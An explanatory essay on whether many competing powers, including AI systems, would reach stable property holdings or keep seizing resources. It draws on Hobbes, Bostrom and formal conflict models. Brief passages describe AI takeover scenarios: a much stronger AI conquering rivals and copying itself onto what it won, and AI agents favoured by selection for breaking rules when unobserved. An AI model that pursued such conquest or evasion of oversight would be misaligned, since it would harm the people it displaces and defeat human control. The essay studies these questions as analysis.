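# Would a future with many competing powers be stable, or would they keep taking resources from one another?

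## What the question asks

In a multipolar future, multiple agents hold independent power and none can overrule the rest. These agents might be states, companies, AI systems, or humanity's distant descendants around other stars. Writers on the long-term future disagree about what would happen to property in such a world. Some expect expropriation, the taking of resources by force or threat without agreed payment, never to stop. In their view, any agent with valuable resources is a target, whoever seizes those resources becomes the next target, and no division of resources lasts.

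In *The Leviathan*, the seventeenth-century English philosopher Hobbes described the same process among individual people. Someone who plants, builds or holds a good piece of land can expect others to band together and take it, and the invaders then face the same danger from somebody else. Hobbes concluded that without a common power over everyone, a thing belongs to a person only "for so long as he can keep it". His remedy was to hand all power to one man or one assembly.

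That remedy may not be available in space. In *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (Nautilus, 2018), Phil Torres argued that settlers would diverge into many species with little reason to trust one another, and that no government could police them, since a signal takes about twenty years to reach even the nearby planet Gliese 581 d. Torres worries more about annihilation than theft, but follows Hobbes in explaining why nobody could feel safe.

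### Worlds with a top authority

A world that does have a top authority is usually called a singleton. In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defined it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Its powers include preventing any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and effectively controlling the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

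Under this definition, the agency could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine too powerful for anyone to thwart, or a human mind copied onto a computer and enhanced until it dominated the world. A singleton may also contain many different agents pursuing their own goals, as a liberal state does. An AI singleton might only guarantee security in the background, so discreetly that its inhabitants hardly noticed it. But a world government on Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach.

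Bostrom's least familiar example of a singleton is a moral code that enforces itself. Suppose a code tells its followers to treat one another better than outsiders. Once enough agents have adopted it and can check on one another well enough, the holdouts gain by joining, and the code may spread to everyone. This blurs the line between one authority and many powers, because a universal rule against theft could look like a singleton too. But Bostrom requires the code to prescribe enough that world society as a whole behaves in a coordinated, goal-directed way. A bare norm of respecting other people's property probably does not prescribe that much, so a world of many owners who follow it still counts as multipolar.

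Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton, which he thought "more likely true than not". He argues partly from history, in which people have organised themselves into ever larger units, from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international bodies. He also argues that surveillance, lie detection and artificial intelligence could all help a central power, and that an agency with a decisive lead in AI or molecular nanotechnology could stop others from catching up. A catastrophe might also build support for a world authority, as the two world wars did for the League of Nations and the United Nations. Bostrom notes that cryptography works against a singleton because it makes strong central control harder.

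The historical trend is the weaker of the two arguments for this hypothesis. Hobbes observed that people who unite against a foreign enemy tend to fall out once the enemy has gone, and a true world authority would have no foreign enemy to hold it together. The argument from a decisive technological lead does not depend on the trend. If the hypothesis is right, endless expropriation is impossible, because the multipolar period would eventually end. Bostrom adds that a singleton might be "perpetually stable" if its security technology could stop any internal challenger from emerging.

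A lasting authority would not necessarily make property last. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) argues that wealth and ownership mean little under a singleton, because the singleton can rearrange holdings as it likes. The essay also argues that capital ownership can continue meaningfully only among many independent agents.

### What "stable" can mean

People who argue about whether a multipolar world would be stable often mean different things by "stable." In the most demanding sense, a distribution of resources is stable if no agent or coalition both can and wants to overturn it, so each owner keeps its holdings. Holdings may be safe because nobody can take them, or because nobody who could take them would gain by doing so. Sales and gifts do not count against stability in this sense, which concerns only what agents take by force or threat.

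People disagree about whether agents would still want one another's resources in the very long run. The LessWrong post *Is the far future inevitably zero sum* describes a universe that a number of agents have divided up completely, with science finished and every agent already using its territory as well as it can. The pessimistic argument is that agents will sooner or later have made every trade that benefits both sides, leaving only the division itself to compete over. The optimistic reply is that agents with different abilities still gain by specialising, and that very large shared computers might be more efficient than small ones. Even if the pessimist is right about trade, it doesn't follow that agents would take one another's resources. They would have a motive to, but they might not profit from it, because fighting uses up resources that both sides value.

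In a looser sense, a future is "stable" if the overall pattern of ownership persists while the owners change. Imagine ten powers, the largest of which always holds about a third of everything, though a different power takes first place every few centuries. The distribution of resources is steady, but individual powers can still lose their territory. The economist Robin Hanson draws a related distinction in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*. Values might stop changing because one immortal power takes over and forbids deviation, or because competition among many evolving entities makes the fittest values the most common. In the second case, the values could settle even as the entities holding them were replaced.

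In the remaining sense, a system is stable if it reaches a state it never leaves. The powers may take any amount from one another before then, and the final state may be a bad one. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* lists three stable ends to a period of rapidly shifting national power: one dominant power, several powers, and existential catastrophe. A single system may also have more than one possible final state. In the model of anarchy in *War or peace?*, individuals adjust their conduct as they learn from repeated encounters, and the population converges on peace or war depending on where it started. A small percentage of "dominators" can be enough to lead everyone into war, because the others gradually imitate them.

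Someone who predicts that powers will keep taking resources from one another denies that owners will keep their holdings, but can still accept that the overall pattern will persist, with constant plunder as a permanent condition. The philosopher William MacAskill allows for this in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), noting that a society might become stuck in a narrow range of trajectories that themselves involve constant change, such as cycles of boom and bust.

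### Four ways it could turn out

The outcome in the original claim is constant taking: seizures continue, and no owner is safe for long.

Another possibility is consolidation, in which the taking ends because one or a few owners have nearly everything. Hoffman argues in *Paths to singleton* that the strong do not already take everything from the weak because conquest uses up many resources, the most valuable resource is often the people themselves, and enslaving them destroys much of their value. An AI far stronger than each of its rivals might escape these limits, since it could conquer them using few resources and then put copies of itself to work on what it had won. In Papazyan's *The Economics of Power Consolidation* (2025), power can consolidate without any such leap in strength. Family lines in the model build up power, pass it on, and use it to win conflicts over resources. A small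 society can approach equality, oligarchy or dictatorship, but past some population size equality always breaks down and power falls to a few. Papazyan has nations in mind, so applying the result to star systems takes an extra argument.

Under secure holdings, by contrast, owners keep what they have with little effort, although no ruler protects them. Guive Assadi, chief of staff at the AI company Mechanize, gave Alaska as an example in an interview with Filan (2026), *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*. Alaskans own property worth roughly a trillion dollars, and the other 49 states have the votes to change the constitution and the strength to take that property. Assadi argues that they leave it alone largely because everyone else would then think "I might be next". Alaska is under a federal government, so the example is better evidence of a motive for restraint than of restraint under anarchy.

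An armed standoff is peaceful but wasteful. Holdings may not change hands for centuries, but their owners spend money on weapons every year. A standoff differs from secure holdings in how much the owners spend, so the boundary is a matter of degree. Hobbes described the kings of his day as standing in the "posture of gladiators", with forts, garrisons and spies along their frontiers. He called this war, because he defined war to include the known readiness to fight as well as the fighting. Yet he thought it far less miserable than war between individuals, since a king's subjects could still work.

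### How much strength is worth

Which of these outcomes to expect depends heavily on what an advantage in strength can buy. Economists describe this with a contest success function, a formula that turns each side's fighting resources into its chance of winning or its share of the prize. The commonest version, which Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contest Functions*, call the workhorse of the economics of conflict, is

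p = x^m / (x^m + y^m)

Here x is one side's fighting resources, y is the other side's, and p is the first side's chance or share. The exponent m is the decisiveness of the contest. Equal forces give each side one half whatever m is. If one side has 2 units and the other has 1, the stronger side's chance at m = 1 is 2/3, or about 0.67. At m = 2 the formula squares the forces, so the chance is 4/5, or 0.80. At m = 0.5 it takes their square roots, so the chance is 1.41/2.41, or about 0.59. As m falls towards zero, the contest becomes a lottery in which strength has no effect, and as m grows without limit, the larger force becomes certain to win.

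A toy calculation shows how m affects the distribution of resources. Suppose p is a side's share of all resources, and each side puts its whole share into the next fight. Each round then raises the ratio between the two sides' shares to the power m. At m = 1, a lead of 2 to 1 stays the same. At m = 2, it grows to 4 to 1, then 16 to 1, then 256 to 1, so resources consolidate on one side. At m = 0.5, the lead shrinks towards equality.

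Real agents also have to decide how to divide their resources between production and fighting, so the tipping point may not be exactly 1. But Hirshleifer (1995) reached a similar conclusion in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, where he called m the "decisiveness parameter". Anarchy can be an orderly system, but it lasts only if decisiveness is low enough and incomes stay above the minimum needed to survive. Otherwise it may dissolve into a hierarchy or a formless condition that Hirshleifer called "amorphy".

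In *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, Hirshleifer (1989) showed that under this formula two rivals never both disarm in equilibrium, meaning a situation in which neither can gain by changing only its own spending. If neither spends anything, they split the prize evenly, but either could then take all of it by spending any amount, so both arm. When two equal rivals compete for a prize of value V, each spends mV/4 (for m up to 2), and they still split the prize evenly.

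| Decisiveness m | Stronger side's chance, 2 against 1 | A 2-to-1 lead after three rounds | Spending by each of two equal rivals, prize worth 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 1.09 to 1 | 12.5 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 2 to 1 | 25 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 256 to 1 | 50 |

At m = 2 the two rivals together spend as much as the prize is worth.

This bleak result depends on the choice of formula. Hirshleifer's alternative makes success depend on the difference between the two forces instead of their ratio:

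p = 1 / (1 + e^(k(y − x)))

The constant k plays the same role as m. A side that spends nothing now keeps some share, so a token force no longer wins everything. With k = 0.04 and a prize worth 100 to each side, neither has a reason to arm, and each keeps 50. If the prize is worth more than 100 to each, the peace fails. If one side values the prize at 400 and the other still values it at 100, the first side arms, and the second gives up without a fight and keeps about 7 percent. Hirshleifer thought the ratio version suited an open battlefield with full information, and the difference version suited conflicts with refuges, poor information and victors who tire. Conflict across interstellar distances sounds more like the latter, though that is a guess, since nobody has seen such a war.

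Both versions can easily represent a defender's advantage by multiplying the defender's forces. The extreme case is defence dominance, where holding a resource takes much less force than seizing it. Coalitions are harder to represent because, as Jia and colleagues explain, the standard derivation of the ratio formula from general principles assumes that a third party's efforts never affect a contest between two others. Hobbes, by contrast, started from the idea that the weakest can kill the strongest by joining with others.

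### Why the answer matters

Many people doubt that anyone alive today can predictably affect the far future, except by preventing extinction, because the effects of their actions would eventually "wash out". Property would fit this pattern if powers kept taking resources from one another, since fair and unfair divisions of the stars would both be undone. But MacAskill argues in the Forethought essay that if star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever receives them first could hold them indefinitely. The choice between finders-keepers, an auction and some agreed principle of allocation would then shape everything afterwards. This would be a case of lock-in, an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely. The choice might also come early, since MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the sun's total output would probably be enough to send small craft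 to every star system in the Milky Way and to every reachable galaxy beyond it. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* describes how one country or company could outgrow its rivals without fighting, by claiming unowned resources within the solar system. The early division would also have lasting effects under consolidation, because a small initial lead could decide who ends up owning nearly everything.

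## The view that many agents would never stop taking from one another

The simplest argument that agents would never stop taking from one another involves three agents. Suppose A, B and C share 90 units of a resource, and any two of them can rob the third without losing anything.

| Event | A holds | B holds | C holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| A and B rob C | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| A and C rob B | 60 | 0 | 30 |
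| B and C rob A | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| A and B rob C | 30 | 60 | 0 |

Both robbers gain every time, so both have a reason to join in. After the last robbery, A and C can rob B, which returns the holdings to 60, 0 and 30, and the same three robberies can then repeat forever. The latest victim keeps the process going because it has nothing and will settle for a modest share, so it can offer one of the robbers a better deal than that robber's current partner can. After the first robbery, for example, C lets A have 60 units and still gains 30.

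No division of the 90 units among the three agents is stable. In any division, at least one agent holds some amount x. The other two can take x and split it, so each gains x/2 by overturning the division. The proof works for any number of agents, as long as all the others together can always rob any single holder.

### Torres's case for permanent fear

Unlike the three robbers, who act out of greed, Torres's diverging species would act out of fear. In a 2018 paper in *Futures*, and the shorter version in *Nautilus*, Torres expects natural selection on different worlds to drive the divergence, and technology for altering bodies and brains to speed it up. Their languages, religions and governments would diverge too. In time these populations would struggle to read one another's intentions, and some might doubt that the others were conscious, and therefore that harming them mattered.

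Distrust of this kind produces what scholars of international relations call a security dilemma. One neighbour starts carrying a knife for protection, the other takes this as a threat and buys a gun, and the escalation can end in violence even if both wanted peace. On Earth a government can stop the escalation, but Torres expects a cosmic government to respond far too late. A ship that left Earth in 2018 at a quarter of the speed of light would reach Gliese 581 d in 2098, and news of its arrival would get back in 2118.

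Torres also expects deterrence to fail. A civilisation can retaliate only if it knows who attacked it, which would be hard to work out among perhaps billions of species. Defences have often lagged behind new weapons, and when a weapon can destroy a civilisation, even a short lag may be fatal. Even a peaceful civilisation might then strike first, to remove a neighbour that could become dangerous later. Torres concludes that civilisations would live in "perpetual anxiety" whenever they were not fighting.

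Some theorists hold that democracies or trading partners rarely fight each other, and neither kind of peace needs a world government. Torres replies that nothing guarantees that space colonies would be democracies or would trade. But *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2018) points out that this shows only that a catastrophic war can't be ruled out, not that one is likely. The post also argues that distance could make conflict less likely rather than more likely. Hobbes's trap arises when people compete for the same scarce things and can see who might take them. Colonies that share no resources and seldom communicate would have little reason to care what was happening 200 light years away.

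Torres has a partial answer to this, because distance hampers police more than it hampers attackers. Police must arrive in time to stop a crime, while a pre-emptive strike can take eighty years and still succeed if the target has not grown too strong. Theft is harder than destruction, though, since the thief has to hold the captured system or ship its contents home. Torres's argument therefore supports the fear that powers would destroy one another more than the idea that they would keep taking one another's stars. Each destroyed civilisation also leaves one fewer competitor, so a long series of such wars might leave only a few powers.

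The astronomer Ćirković (2018), in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, objects that Torres treats all distances alike. Signals take minutes or hours to cross the solar system and years or decades to travel between nearby stars. Ćirković considers the longer delays comparable to those ancient empires coped with, especially if people come to live much longer, and argues that only delays of millennia or more, across a galaxy or between galaxies, would have even some of the effects Torres describes. If so, a common authority could govern a cluster of neighbouring stars, though the galaxy might still contain many such authorities.

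### Whether the motives for aggression would survive

Ćirković's main reply is that Torres cannot simply assume postbiological minds would have human motives. Hobbes described biological humans, whose aggression, territoriality and favouritism towards kin come from natural selection. Torres's future is supposed to be postbiological, with minds that design themselves and their successors, and Ćirković argues that leaving the old drives behind is essential to such a change. His example is the uploaded minds in Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, who can easily copy themselves and send the copies across the galaxy. They have no genes to pass on and no threatening environment to select among them. Ćirković accepts that divergent goals and ideologies could still cause conflict, but says that conflict need not involve aggression, and that anyone who thinks these other causes would dominate has to show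 it.

The weak point in this reply is its assumption that selection acts only on biological organisms. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that selection acts on any systems that vary, persist or get copied, and differ in how well they spread. AI agents fit that description, and their generations could pass in minutes. Hendrycks expects competition to favour agents with weaker scruples, because an agent willing to break the law when nobody is looking has more options than one that always obeys it.

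Ćirković argues similarly elsewhere in the same paper that an AI that wanted only to make spaceships would easily defeat one that wanted only to make paperclips, and that the winner's values would then fill the universe. This is selection among postbiological agents, and it works partly through conflict. But selection favours the agents that spread best, and those need not be aggressive. If empty stars are plentiful and occupied ones take a lot of resources to attack, agents that settle quickly and leave their neighbours alone will spread best.

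### Fear without aggression

Rational agents may attack without any of these drives, such as hatred or territorial instinct, if they have something to lose and enough doubt about their neighbour. Suppose two neighbours care only about resources. Each gets 2 units if both keep the peace and 1 unit if both attack. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 1.5 units and the victim gets nothing. Neither wants to attack a neighbour it knows will be peaceful, since 1.5 is less than 2. But if the neighbour will keep the peace with probability p, keeping the peace is worth 2p on average and attacking is worth 1.5p + (1 − p), so attacking is better whenever p is below 2/3.

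One chance in three is a lot of doubt, but Schaefer and Sohn (2021), in *Unravelling into war*, showed how a small suspicion can grow. In their model a lone attacker gets 3 units instead of 1.5, so robbery pays. Most agents, however, dislike inequality in either direction. Such an agent's satisfaction equals its own resources minus α times the gap between the two sides, where α measures its modesty. Attacking a peaceful partner yields 3 − 3α, so an agent with α of at least 1/3 has no wish to do it. That agent will keep the peace only if the chance that its partner does the same is at least

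1/2 + 1/(6α)

For α = 1 this is 2/3. For α = 1/3 it is 1, so the agent needs to be certain.

Suppose α is spread evenly across the population from 1/3 to 1. Peace can last, because nobody gains by attacking if everyone expects peace. General war can also last, because no one wants to be the only one holding back. Now extend the range slightly below 1/3, so that 1 percent of agents would rather rob a peaceful partner. The most nervous of the others would keep the peace only if they were certain their partner would too, so they now attack. That raises the risk for the next most nervous. If we apply the formula repeatedly, the share willing to keep the peace falls from 99 percent to 98, 97, 96, 94, 93, 91, 88, 83, 73 and 40, and then to zero. Each agent can work out the whole chain in advance and attack immediately, without going through these rounds.

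Schaefer and Sohn wanted to derive Hobbes's war without assuming "dominators", which they define as agents who enjoy being ahead of others. The 1 percent prefer exploiting a peaceful partner to cooperating with one, but this does not make them dominators. If nobody has that preference and everyone knows it, peace remains possible in the model. A very small number of exploiters is therefore enough to cause war in the model, and even if there were none, it would be enough for everyone to believe there were. Torres's species, which cannot understand one another, would find that belief hard to dispel.

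Hun Chung's *Hobbes's State of Nature* (2015) also treats uncertainty, rather than selfishness, as the main cause of the war. In Chung's model, as Schaefer and Sohn explain, everyone attacks if there are enough dominators or if everyone values survival highly enough. Ćirković could use the second condition to make a better reply than the one about inherited drives, because an uploaded mind with copies around many stars loses much less in any one attack and so has less reason to strike first.

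Negotiation would reduce the danger but might not remove it. Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, find that when the parties have different information about the balance of power, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace. They add that the risk grows when nobody can enforce a treaty. This is good evidence that rational agents might sometimes fight, but it falls well short of showing that they would fight for ever.

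### How a few attackers teach the rest

These models assume that agents reason from shared knowledge about what everyone else is like. Peter Vanderschraaf thought this assumption unrealistic under anarchy, so *War or peace?* drops it and uses a model in which agents learn from experience. The assumption would be even less realistic among alien species.

Vanderschraaf divides agents into moderates, who most want mutual cooperation, and dominators, who most want to exploit the cooperation of others. Preferences also vary at random within each group, so two moderates may differ in how much risk they will accept before they strike first, which Hobbes called anticipation. The agents meet others blindly, see how each encounter turns out, and adopt whatever conduct has worked best. They do not plan ahead or try to influence what others learn.

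One moderate might stay peaceful until a tenth of encounters turn violent, while another tolerates up to a fifth. Dominators are too rare to provoke the second moderate, but they may push the first past its limit. The first then starts attacking too, so the second meets more violence and may also reach its limit. Every moderate would still prefer general peace, but each has learned that acting peacefully doesn't benefit them.

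In computer simulations of this process, some populations still settled into peace, but Vanderschraaf concluded that war under anarchy is inevitable in most realistic circumstances. Schaefer and Sohn read the model as requiring some dominators for war ("no dominators, no war"), though any proportion is enough, however small. They also note that a simulation shows a statistical regularity and cannot prove that the outcome must follow.

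The result depends heavily on how the agents meet. Encounters are blind, so moderates cannot avoid known dominators, deal only with partners they trust, or band together to defeat the few who cause trouble. A civilisation that can watch its neighbours for centuries before dealing with them is in a better position. Schaefer and Sohn point out that if the same powers meet repeatedly with no known last meeting, standard game theory predicts neither war nor peace, because rational players can sustain either.

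Even if every power were at war, they wouldn't necessarily keep taking resources from one another. When both sides attack in Schaefer and Sohn's model, each ends up with 1 unit instead of 2, and neither gains at the other's expense. These models explain why owners would never feel safe, but the most likely result may be an armed standoff in which resources rarely change hands.

### Why stable systems may mislead

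Sceptics argue that survivorship bias explains why most systems with many competing parties, such as forests, markets and the international system, seem stable. People who hope that many powerful AIs would keep one another in check often rely on this apparent stability. But a complex system that has lasted a long time has probably reached some kind of equilibrium, and those that did not are no longer there to observe. Even when a system lasts, its original participants may not. Hundreds of cichlid fish species have disappeared from Lake Victoria, Guam has lost most of its forest birds, and most start-up companies fail.

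This is a fair warning against assuming that today's powers would all find a secure place in a new order, but it doesn't support the claim that instability would be permanent. If unstable arrangements keep breaking down until a stable one appears, a system is more likely to have reached a stable arrangement the longer it runs. That arrangement could be a cycle, as with predators and prey, whose numbers rise and fall without either dying out, or it could equally be a world with fewer owners. Lake Victoria's extinctions look more like consolidation than like a cycle in which losers recover.

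### What endless taking requires

The three-agent cycle depends on coalitions never lasting. Over its repeating part, A holds 60, 0 and 30 units in turn, an average of 30, while B averages 35 and C averages 25. If A and B had stayed together after the first robbery, each would have kept 45 for good. A far-sighted A should therefore refuse C's offer of 60, unless A suspects that B is about to accept a similar offer, in which case A does better to betray B first. Mistrust can break up an alliance just as it breaks up a peace, so the view holds only if agents either look just one step ahead or cannot rely on their partners. Pillage games, in which any coalition can take freely from a less powerful one, allow a more careful test of this.

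Attacks must also use up few resources. Suppose each of the two robbers uses up 5 units in an attack. They then gain only if the victim holds more than 10, and every robbery destroys 10 of the original 90 units. After eight robberies at most, nothing worth stealing remains. Taking can continue after that only if new income, such as the output of a star, keeps replacing what the fighting destroys. If each robber has to spend 15 units, the equal division is safe from the start, because the robbers would use up as much as the 30 units they took. Ćirković thinks plunder between stars would hardly ever be worth the trouble.

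Finally, the cycle can continue only if any two agents can always rob the third, however rich it has become. In models of conquest, greater wealth usually brings greater strength. If strength were proportional to holdings, A would be safe after the second robbery, with 60 units against a combined 30 for B and C, and could go on to take the rest.

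## The view that taking would end with one or a few owners

If strength grows with wealth, each robbery makes the next one easier for the robber and leaves fewer rivals able to take anything back. On this view, constant taking is temporary because it eventually leaves too few owners to sustain it. *The Strategy of Conquest* (Dziubiński, Goyal and Minarsch, 2017) models in detail how this could happen.

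### How one war leads to the next

The model is a network of kingdoms, where a link between two kingdoms means that either can attack the other. Each kingdom has a fixed amount of resources and a ruler who wants more. One ruler is picked at random and can either keep the peace or attack a neighbour with all the kingdom's resources. The winner takes all the loser's resources and borders, which may bring new neighbours within reach, and the loser is out of the game. An attacker who wins can immediately attack another neighbour. The game ends when every remaining ruler prefers peace. All the rulers look ahead and know that the others do too.

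A contest success function with decisiveness m gives the odds in each war. Suppose a ruler with 2 units fights a ruler with 1, and the winner gets all 3.

| Decisiveness m | Richer side's chance | Richer side's average holding after war (starts with 2) | Poorer side's average holding after war (starts with 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 1.76 | 1.24 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 2.40 | 0.60 |
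| 4 | 0.94 | 2.82 | 0.18 |

The two averages always add up to 3, so whatever one ruler gains on average by fighting, the other loses. Unless m is exactly 1, one of them therefore gains by fighting. The richer ruler gains when m is above 1, and the poorer ruler gains when m is below 1.

Adding a third kingdom makes war more tempting still. Suppose three kingdoms have 1 unit each, at m = 2. If A attacks B, each has an even chance of winning. The winner then fights C with 2 units against 1, and wins with probability 0.8. A and B each end up with everything 40 percent of the time, and C 20 percent. On average A and B get 1.2 units each, which is more than the 1 unit they would have kept in peace, and C gets 0.6. A and B therefore exploit C by fighting each other, whereas in the robbery cycle among three agents, two had to cooperate to exploit the third.

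Dziubiński and colleagues prove that something similar happens whenever m is above 1 and there are at least three kingdoms. The richest ruler gains on average from every war in a campaign against all the others, so there is always someone who wants to keep fighting until one ruler is left. The other rulers expect this and know that if they wait, they will face an opponent who has grown, so even the poorest ruler attacks a neighbour at the first opportunity. The fighting stops only when one ruler holds every kingdom. The proof works for any network in which a path links every pair of kingdoms.

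Each victory makes a ruler more likely to win the next war. If all the kingdoms start equal and m is 2, a ruler wins the first war with probability 0.5, the second with 0.8, the third with 0.9 and the fourth with 0.94. The model therefore predicts that any one ruler is unlikely to get through the early wars, but that one who does will grow rapidly.

A ruler's chance of ending up with everything depends on position as well as wealth. The paper calls a ruler strong if there is some order of attack in which that ruler is always richer than the next opponent, and weak otherwise. As m rises, the chance that a weak ruler ends up with everything falls towards zero. Fewer borders leave more rulers trapped behind richer neighbours. In one example with ten kingdoms, two rulers are weak if all the kingdoms border one another, and four are weak if there are only nine borders.

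In this basic version each war removes a kingdom, so ten kingdoms can fight at most nine wars. Endless taking is impossible by assumption, so this version is poor evidence that taking would end. The 2019 revision of the paper includes a better test, in which the winner of a battle gains only one territory and the loser can try to win it back. Small rulers may now take territories back and forth for a long time. But a ruler is eliminated when it loses its last territory, so a ruler with many territories can survive more defeats than a ruler with one. Dziubiński and colleagues prove that in this version one ruler eventually takes everything if only two rulers are left or if every kingdom borders every other, even when m is below 1.

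### What could stop a conqueror

An empire can grow only as far as its network reaches. If fleets can attack neighbouring stars but can't cross between galaxies, the model predicts one owner per galaxy. The universe as a whole would then have a great many owners, each safe from the others.

War also destroys resources, and the basic model leaves this out. In a 2020 revision, Dziubiński and colleagues assume that each war destroys a fraction δ of what the two sides have between them. A ruler with x units who attacks a neighbour with y units then ends up, on average, with

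p × (x + y) × (1 − δ)

In the example with 2 units against 1, the richer side stops gaining from war at m = 2 once war destroys a sixth of the total. At m = 0.5, the poorer side stops gaining once war destroys about a fifth. Neither side wants to fight if the destruction is greater than that. At m = 1, any destruction is enough to keep the peace. Risk aversion has the same effect as destruction, since a cautious ruler prefers 2 units for certain to a gamble worth slightly more on average.

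The destruction caused by war also affects which neighbours are worth attacking. Suppose a ruler has 10 units, m is 2, and each war destroys a tenth of the total. Attacking is worthwhile only if the neighbour has between about 1.3 and 7.7 units. A smaller neighbour has too little to make up for the damage, and a larger one is too likely to win.

A small state can therefore protect two large ones from each other. In the paper's example, three kingdoms lie in a row, the outer two have 10 and 9 units, m is 16, and each war destroys a fifth of the two sides' combined resources. If the middle kingdom has less than 1.79 units, nobody attacks. If it has 1, for example, the ruler with 10 could easily conquer it, but would then have only 8.8 units (11 minus a fifth) and would face a neighbour with 9. If the two large kingdoms shared a border, the richer would attack at once.

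If m is below 1, peace is possible in the basic version even when war destroys nothing. The poorer side then gains from a war between two rulers, but each ruler would rather let others fight and attack the winner later. If everyone expects the first war to set off a fight to the finish, nobody may want to start it. Dziubiński and colleagues computed thousands of random examples with ten kingdoms and found peace more often when the kingdoms had similar resources. A very rich kingdom ruins this kind of peace because every other ruler wants to capture it.

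The rulers in all these versions fight alone, which is a strange assumption when a conqueror threatens them all. The 2020 revision lets them pool their resources in defence. If anyone may join and m is high, one ruler takes over only by starting with more than half of all resources. But if allies have to be connected to one another without crossing the attacker's land, a ruler can take over with much less. For example, suppose nine kingdoms lie in a row, with 5 units in the middle one and 1 unit in each of the others. The four on either side can pool only 4 units, so the middle ruler can defeat each side in turn with only 38 percent of the total.

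Whether taking ends in one owner thus depends as much on alliances and the cost of war as on m. There is little evidence about m itself. Dziubiński and colleagues say they found no clear measurements of it and rely on military writers such as Clausewitz, who thought an army twice the size of its opponent almost never lost.

### The first Chinese empire

The main historical case for this view is China between 475 and 221 BC, when seven major states fought one another almost continuously. Until about 360 BC the armies were fairly small and no major state disappeared. Then Shang Yang, a minister in the western state of Qin, registered all adult men for taxes and military service. Wars became much larger, and a defeated state was far more likely to lose everything. Qin conquered Han in 230 BC, Wei in 225, Chu in 223, and Zhao and Yan in 222. The last rival, Qi, surrendered in 221.

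The model predicts a long deadlock followed by six conquests in a decade. Dziubiński and colleagues add that the new empire stopped at natural barriers: forests to the south, deserts and the Tibetan Plateau to the west, wasteland to the north and the Pacific to the east. The order of conquest fits the model less well. When m is above 1, a conqueror should usually attack the weakest neighbours first, and Han, the first to fall, was one of the two weakest states. But Yan, whose army was the same size as Han's at about 300,000, survived almost to the end, while Chu, whose army of 800,000 matched Qin's, fell third. Qin first invaded Chu with 200,000 men against about 500,000 and failed, then succeeded with 600,000.

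Qin's success also depended on its rivals not uniting against it. Together the seven states had about 3.7 million soldiers, of whom Qin had 22 percent. The other six outnumbered it by more than three to one, so a full defensive alliance should have stopped it. Qin worked against such an alliance by befriending distant states while attacking nearby ones.

The paper lists other empires that fit, including those of Rome, Cyrus, Alexander and the first Arab caliphs. In all these cases somebody won, but a fair test would also count regions where states fought for centuries and none absorbed the rest, as in Europe after Rome. The model also stops at victory, so it doesn't predict how long an empire lasts. The Qin dynasty, for example, collapsed about fifteen years after unifying China.

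### How power could concentrate without conquest

In Papazyan's model, family lines compete in every period for a single prize, such as public money, natural resources or favourable laws, but they never conquer one another. The power that helps them win could be money for lobbying, political connections or weapons. Some of it decays between generations, and each generation decides how much to add. The costs are convex: each extra unit added in the same period costs more than the one before, which makes it expensive to get far ahead quickly.

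The odds depend on differences in power, through a standard version of Hirshleifer's difference formula that covers any number of players. If a player's chance of winning is p and the prize is worth 1, a little extra power is worth this much per unit:

k × p × (1 − p)

This value is highest when p is one half, and it produces two opposing effects. Closely matched rivals both gain a lot from extra power, so both build it up and neither gets ahead. Economists call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. If one rival has a 90 percent chance of winning, extra power is worth only 36 percent as much as it is between equals. The weaker rival may then give up, which is the discouragement effect.

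More players make it harder to stay equal. Among N equal players, each has a 1/N chance of winning, so extra power is worth k(N − 1)/N². At k = 4, this value is 1 for two players, 0.64 for five, 0.36 for ten and 0.28 for thirteen. Armed equality can last only while this value exceeds the cost of maintaining the last unit of power. In one of Papazyan's simulations that cost is 0.3, so twelve equal players could all stay armed but thirteen could not.

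In a large group, a player who gets ahead also has more reason to keep seeking power. Suppose one of ten players has a 30 percent chance of winning and the other nine share the rest equally. Extra power is then worth about three times as much to the leader as to any of the others, and the gap tends to widen. Power ends up with a dictator or a few oligarchs.

The limit on the group's size doesn't depend on the size of the population. If the oligarchs are far more powerful than everyone else, the others hardly affect their odds, and the earlier test for equal players applies among the oligarchs. With the numbers above, up to twelve oligarchs could share power in a society of billions.

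### Which assumptions carry Papazyan's result

The most important assumption is that the prize stays the same size however many players compete for it. If each new player instead adds 1 unit to the prize, extra power in the same example is worth 4(N − 1)/N, which rises from 2 towards 4 as the population grows. This is always well above 0.3, so armed equality can survive at any population size. Papazyan accepts in an appendix that equality can last if resources grow fast enough with population. While settlers are still reaching empty stars, each new power brings its own resources, so a growing prize seems the better assumption. Once every reachable star has an owner, the total is fixed, and adding more powers would make equality fragile again.

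Equality can also survive if nobody is armed. Everyone then has the same chance of winning, and nobody starts to build power if the first unit takes more to build than it is worth. In the same simulation the first unit takes 0.75 to build, so unarmed equality is stable with four or more players, although a society has to start close to it to settle there. Papazyan's argument therefore rules out only armed equality, so the conclusion that only dictatorships and small oligarchies survive in large societies needs a qualification.

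The players in the main model also care only about their own period. Papazyan notes that if they were patient enough, armed equality would be the only stable outcome. The model puts a ceiling on power, and a patient player will always accept a one-time loss to reach it in return for better odds from then on. Papazyan treats this as a technicality, but it could reverse the prediction for AI systems that expect to exist for millions of years, leaving them in an armed standoff among equals.

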